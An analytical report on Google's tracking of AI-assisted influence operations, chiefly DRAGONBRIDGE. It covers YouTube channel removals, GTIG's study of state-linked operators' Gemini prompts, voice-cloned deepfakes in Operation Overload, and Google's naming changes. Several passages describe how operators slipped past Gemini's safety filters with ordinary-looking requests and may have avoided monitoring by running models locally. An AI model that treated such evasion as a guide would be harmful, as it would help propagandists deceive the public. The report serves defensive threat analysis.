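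Most of the videos were essays in which an AI-generated voice argued a point over relevant footage. Some channels also used avatars from Synthesia, whose presenters had appeared in the Wolf News clips, or from the Chinese company Sogou. A typical subject was China's supposed victory in the contest over computer chips. Several channels claimed that China had made a 1-nanometre chip without the lithography machines that chipmakers normally need.

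ASPI did not tie the campaign to DRAGONBRIDGE, which it mentioned as an example of a network that had failed to attract a large audience. The operator probably spoke Mandarin, but its behaviour did not closely match that of any known state actor. ASPI's preliminary view was that a company might be running the channels with some direction, funding or encouragement from the Chinese state. Jacinta Keast, who co-wrote the report, gave part of the reasoning in Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds*. She said that much of the content came from stories that had probably first appeared in mainland media, and that the channels made too little effort to earn money for a purely commercial operation. The lack of effort is rather weak evidence, since a commercial operation may also be poorly run.

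ASPI wrote that YouTube would have to investigate whether the 120 million views came from genuine viewers, manipulation or both. It saw signs of a genuine audience in the comments. Keast said some viewers had complained about the artificial voices, which an operator would not normally have its own accounts do.

ASPI gave YouTube its findings on 7 December 2023. By the next day YouTube had removed 19 of the channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam. In a statement to The New York Times, excerpted in beSpacific's *Pro-China YouTube Network Used AI to Malign US Report Finds*, YouTube welcomed outside research and said it had invested heavily in detecting such operations. Yet these channels had been publishing for about a year and a half, while the "secret history" channels seem to have lasted days. The difference in lifespan alone could explain much of the gap in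 views.

Google's bulletin for the last quarter of 2023 has no entry that clearly matches "Shadow Play". In February 2024, TAG reported removing 31 channels linked to China that criticised American technology and promoted Chinese technology in English. It listed them separately from DRAGONBRIDGE's channels. They may have been the remains of the "Shadow Play" network, though Google did not use that name. Google did not say in the February entry, nor YouTube in its statement, whether the views were real, though Google could have determined this from its own records.

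*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a more recent network with even larger totals. Its 26 English- and Russian-language channels mixed real news, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with invented events, and five of them had AI-generated anchors. Together the channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, and 23 were still active when DFRLab published the report in March 2026. DFRLab did not attribute them to any government. One channel accounted for more than a billion of the views, and some of the channels were years old and had probably changed purpose in 2025, so an unknown part of the total may have nothing to do with AI. Even if that part is large, a synthetic voice or face does not seem to prevent a channel from finding an audience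 when its subject is popular and the platform does not intervene.

### The forecast for the American election

Taiwan's election also showed TAG how DRAGONBRIDGE prepared for a known date. The network usually responded to breaking news within a few weeks with hurried, lower-quality videos, but it made material for expected events in advance and released it in bulk. Butler considered it "highly likely" that the network would do this again for significant events, including the American general election in November 2024. In May it had already begun posting about American campus protests over the Israel-Hamas war, and some of the videos were made to look like television news, with an anchor and dramatic music.

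Microsoft also expected China to create and amplify AI content around that year's major elections. The company had noticed accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party asking Americans about divisive subjects, possibly to learn which ones split voters most.

Google removed 6,318 DRAGONBRIDGE YouTube channels in October 2024, 5,028 in November and 10,291 in December, according to its bulletin for the quarter. The total is more than twice that of the first quarter, but the bulletin does not link the increase to the American election. It mentions the election in entries on Russian and Iranian campaigns and in one entry that names no country. For DRAGONBRIDGE, it repeats Google's usual description of posts about China and American foreign affairs. Google used almost the same words for January 2024, when the network was running its largest AI campaign against Taiwan's president, so the bulletin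 neither confirms Butler's forecast nor rules it out.

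## What passed to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024, TAG and Mandiant's intelligence staff were part of a single unit, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). Google had agreed to buy Mandiant for $5.4 billion in 2022, but TAG and Mandiant continued to publish separately and often used different names for the same hackers. In May 2024, *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence* (Potti and Joyce, 2024) announced a product of that name for paying customers. It combined Mandiant's knowledge from investigating break-ins with data from VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. Later that year, Google began signing its research as GTIG.

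The leadership came from Mandiant. Sandra Joyce, a Mandiant vice president in 2023, had become vice president of Google Threat Intelligence by the product launch. She still held that title in November 2025, when she wrote about GTIG's findings on AI-enabled malware.

TAG and Mandiant had complementary information about the same campaigns. TAG had Google's account records but saw much less activity on other companies' sites, where Mandiant had followed DRAGONBRIDGE. Mandiant's investigators also worked inside the networks of organisations that hackers had broken into.

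### Reading the operators' prompts

The new group also had a source of evidence that neither team had used in its earlier public reports on propaganda. When TAG studied a DRAGONBRIDGE video, it had to work out from the finished product how the operators had made it. If the same operators used Gemini, Google's AI assistant, GTIG could read what they had typed.

GTIG published its first findings from this source in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. GTIG started from hacking groups and influence operations it already tracked, used technical signals to match them to Gemini accounts, and examined the prompts from those accounts. Analysts read some themselves and used a language model to help with the rest.

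The matching matters because most of the prompts were unremarkable. A student might also ask for a summary of a Taiwanese politician's views on China. Such a request is evidence about an influence operation only if GTIG correctly identified who made it, and Google did not publish the signals GTIG relied on.

The requests were ordinary, which also helps explain why Gemini's safety filters did little to stop this work. Google reported that the assistant refused elaborate or openly malicious requests but helped with common tasks such as summarising and writing. An influence operation is defined by deceptive conduct, which a filter usually can't detect from a request to rewrite an article.

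### What the influence operations asked for

Iran-linked groups made three quarters of all the influence-operation prompts. Google gave the following breakdown.

| Country | Groups using Gemini | Share of activity | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | Three quarters of all influence-operation prompts | Writing, rewriting, translation, research |
| China | 3 | No national share given; DRAGONBRIDGE made up about three quarters of the Chinese activity | Mostly general research |
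| Russia | 4 | No national share given; one group, KRYMSKYBRIDGE, made up half of the Russian activity | Research, translation, some writing |

The Iranian operators asked Gemini to make English text sound like a native speaker's, to rewrite passages about immigration and crime in a particular style, and to draft a report critical of Bahrain. They also asked for headlines that would rank well in search engines and for advice on getting more engagement on social media. The last two requests suggest that at least some of them cared about finding an audience.

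DRAGONBRIDGE used Gemini mainly to look things up. Its operators asked about the features of social media platforms and about current events and politics abroad, especially in the United States and Taiwan. They had it write articles or other content in only a handful of cases. Chinese groups also asked for a profile for a media company, presumably as cover for a fake outlet, and a summary of a film trailer about a Chinese dissident.

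DRAGONBRIDGE was the most prolific influence operation GTIG tracked, but it was a fairly minor user of Gemini. If Iran accounted for three quarters of the prompts, China and Russia together accounted for at most a quarter. DRAGONBRIDGE made three quarters of the Chinese prompts, which would be about 19 percent of the total if Russia had made none. Its real share must have been smaller, because Russia made some. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so DRAGONBRIDGE could have made dozens or many thousands.

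Half of the Russian activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which Google linked to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40 percent came from people associated with organisations that the late businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin had controlled. Some Russian operators asked how to build chatbots and how to connect software to language models. Google thought they might want to run AI on their own infrastructure, where an American company could not watch them.

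Google judged overall that AI made these groups faster without giving them new abilities. It reported that DRAGONBRIDGE kept using AI-generated presenters through 2024, and that Google closed the channels as soon as it discovered them. It also repeated TAG's conclusion about the channels' engagement, but gave no new viewing figures to support it.

### What Gemini's records leave out

The January 2025 study covered only the Gemini web application, so it could not measure how much propagandists used AI in general. It would not include operators who used another company's assistant or ran a downloaded model on their own computers, or groups that GTIG had not yet identified.

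Google acknowledged part of this problem when it tried to explain why Russian hackers used Gemini so little. It suggested that they might have been avoiding Western services that could monitor them, using Russian tools, running models locally or preferring a different Western product. The same explanations could apply to propagandists. Iran's three-quarters share may therefore mean that Iranian operators relied on AI more than others did, or only that they were less careful about which service they used.

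DRAGONBRIDGE made its synthetic newsreaders with other companies' products, so someone who saw only its Gemini prompts would conclude that it used AI mostly for research.

Another example is CopyCop, a pro-Russian operation that ran fake American and European news sites. Google noted that some of the sites' published stories contained metadata showing that someone had told a language model to rewrite real news articles with a political slant. Google did not say that the model was Gemini.

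In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used its products. The operators hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), about a dozen outlets had published nearly 100 articles under the Iranian operation's seven false bylines. Google could not have learned from Gemini's records what these operators typed into ChatGPT. A reasonable estimate of how much propagandists use AI would require data from several companies, and even that data would not cover models that people run themselves.

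### APT42 and the link from prompt to attack

GTIG's evidence about hackers was stronger in one respect, because it could sometimes connect a prompt to a later attack. APT42, the Iranian group that phished both American presidential campaigns in 2024, accounted for over 30 percent of Gemini use by Iranian hackers in the January 2025 study. The group used Gemini to research defence experts, translate text into fluent English and tailor text to an American defence organisation.

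These requests fit the group's habit of starting with a harmless, well-informed email. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that by late 2025 the group was giving Gemini a target's biography and asking for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reported that the group had also tried to build a tool for searching stolen or otherwise sensitive personal data with plain-language questions, such as who owned a phone number or where a person had travelled.

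The clearest link between a prompt and an attack involved a different group, UNC6418, which GTIG had not attributed to any country. The group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. GTIG published nothing comparable for an influence operation, such as a match between an article in an operator's Gemini history and one on a website.

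### The influence findings of the AI Threat Tracker

The two reports just mentioned are part of a series that Google began as a follow-up to the January 2025 study. Google published more editions in May, September and November 2026. The series is mainly about hacking, and the first three editions give influence operations only a few paragraphs each.

In November 2025, Google reported that propagandists were still using Gemini for research, writing and translation. Some had also asked for help with tools to automate parts of their work. GTIG had not found the resulting articles published anywhere, and it had no evidence that the automation worked. It concluded that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough for influence operations.

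Google reached the same conclusion in the February 2026 edition, and added that people from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda for digital platforms and physical media such as printed posters. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that it had not seen the generated content in the wild. Perhaps GTIG could tell from the prompts what the material was for, but not whether anyone had used it.

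Failing to find an article is only weak evidence that nobody published it. An operator who translated the text, rewrote it or posted it in a private group would make it difficult to match with a Gemini conversation. A printed poster would be even harder to find. GTIG did not explain how it searched or what share of the generated material it tried to trace.

In May 2026, Google still saw no breakthrough by influence operators, but it reported that they appeared to be having more success building tools for their work. More of them were also using AI-generated narration to discuss contentious political subjects.

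Its example was Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that had long made fake videos in the style of news organisations. GTIG found a video that began with part of a real report by a real journalist. The operators had added a montage of other footage, in which a voice that sounded like the journalist's delivered a false message. A viewer who recognised the journalist from the opening might reasonably assume that the rest was genuine.

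GTIG suspected voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a particular speaker, because the match with the original was so close. It did not name the software or report how many people had watched. Even so, the summary at the start of the May edition cites the campaign as an example of operators producing deepfakes "at scale". The published evidence shows a plausible improvement to an established trick, but not that the operators were producing deepfakes at scale.

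Operation Overload also differed from DRAGONBRIDGE's "secret history" videos about Taiwan's president in using cloned voices rather than stock avatars. Viewers may already trust the person whose voice is cloned, whereas a stock avatar has no reputation and gives them little reason to believe what it reads out. If AI does make propaganda more persuasive, cloning a voice seems more likely to achieve that than inventing a newsreader, though Google's account contains nothing that would test this.

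The September 2026 findings were similar. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), Google saw productivity gains in translation, writing and persona building but no major leap. Iranian operators were using one AI system to write prompts for another, which generated images for their false personas. Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Such bots could answer real people individually, which DRAGONBRIDGE's repetitive comments never did.

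Google's assessment of hacking changed much more over the same period. In January 2025 it had found no new capabilities. By May 2026 it described a previously unknown software flaw that criminals had probably found and exploited with AI's help, and the November 2026 edition opened with attackers' move to autonomous systems of several AI agents. GTIG was evidently willing to report a breakthrough when it saw one, which makes its steadier view of propaganda more believable. However, the first three editions use almost identical words to report no breakthrough in influence operations, and Google never explained what would count as one.

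Productivity gains may also matter more to some operations than to others. DRAGONBRIDGE already produced many videos that few people watched, so writing faster would help it little. A small group that knows its audience but writes poor English could gain a great deal from AI.

The editions of November 2025 and of February and May 2026 do not name DRAGONBRIDGE. They mostly identify influence operations by country, although they name individual hacking groups. They also omit the percentages that Google gave in January 2025, so readers cannot tell whether DRAGONBRIDGE's use of Gemini grew, shrank or stopped.

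### The bulletin loses TAG's name

Google's quarterly list of removed influence campaigns kept TAG's name for more than a year after the merger. The editions for the second and third quarters of 2025 were labelled with both TAG and Trust & Safety, the part of Google that enforces its content rules. Google last updated the final TAG Bulletin, for the fourth quarter, on 29 January 2026. The next edition was Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026).

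Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) carries only the Trust & Safety label. GTIG still studied propaganda, and in June 2026 *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) examined the wider network of pro-Russian influence campaigns. But Google now published its takedown counts and its analysis under different names, so readers had to connect them themselves.

The list had also grown, from seven entries in the first edition to more than 150 in the second quarter of 2026. Many of the newer entries concern domestic politics in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Korea, and about half do not link the campaign to any country. Only three credit an outside organisation (DFRLab twice and Meta once), whereas every entry in the first edition did. This may mean Google had become better at finding campaigns itself, but it also leaves readers with less outside corroboration.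 The entries still give no viewing figures and do not mention AI.

By far the largest entries concern a network linked to China. Google removed 1,763 of the network's YouTube channels in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June, an average of about 100 a day. The next largest entry, for a campaign supporting an Indian political party, covers 992 channels.

The bulletin does not name the Chinese network, but it is very probably DRAGONBRIDGE. Google describes the network's posts about China and American foreign affairs in nearly the same sentence TAG used in 2024, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Takes Down Influence Campaigns Tied to China, Indonesia, and Russia* (2024). The removals under that description in early 2024 also matched TAG's total for DRAGONBRIDGE. If the network is the same, its removals compare as follows.

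| Quarter | YouTube channels removed |
|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 9,713 |
| October to December 2024 | 21,637 |
| January to March 2026 | 5,952 |
| April to June 2026 | 9,173 |

DRAGONBRIDGE was therefore still creating or buying channels in large numbers almost seven years after Google's first removals. The figures do not show whether its activity was rising or falling, because a quarter with few removals could mean that the operators had slowed down, Google had missed more of their channels, or Google had blocked more accounts before they could open channels.

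The same bulletin also leaves a Russian network unnamed. Google removed 1,192 channels over the quarter from a campaign that it linked to "a Russian consulting firm". It had described KRYMSKYBRIDGE the same way in January 2025, so the two are probably one network. If Google had used the name, readers could have compared the group's Gemini prompts with its YouTube channels.

### One set of names

TAG and Mandiant had named hacking groups differently, and for a while GTIG printed both names. In November 2025, for example, Google called a Russian group "APT28 (aka FROZENLAKE)", using Mandiant's label followed by TAG's. On 25 July 2026 it announced a single system of two-word names, as The Stack's *What's in a name* reported. APT28 became LAKE RELIC and APT42 became CALANQUE ION, both of which keep part of TAG's label and drop Mandiant's number.

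The table of old and new names that Google published with the naming system does not include DRAGONBRIDGE, a network TAG had tracked for years. By then, Google had stopped using TAG's name on the bulletin, which did not name DRAGONBRIDGE either. Anyone following the network through Google's takedown figures has to recognise it from a one-sentence description of its videos.
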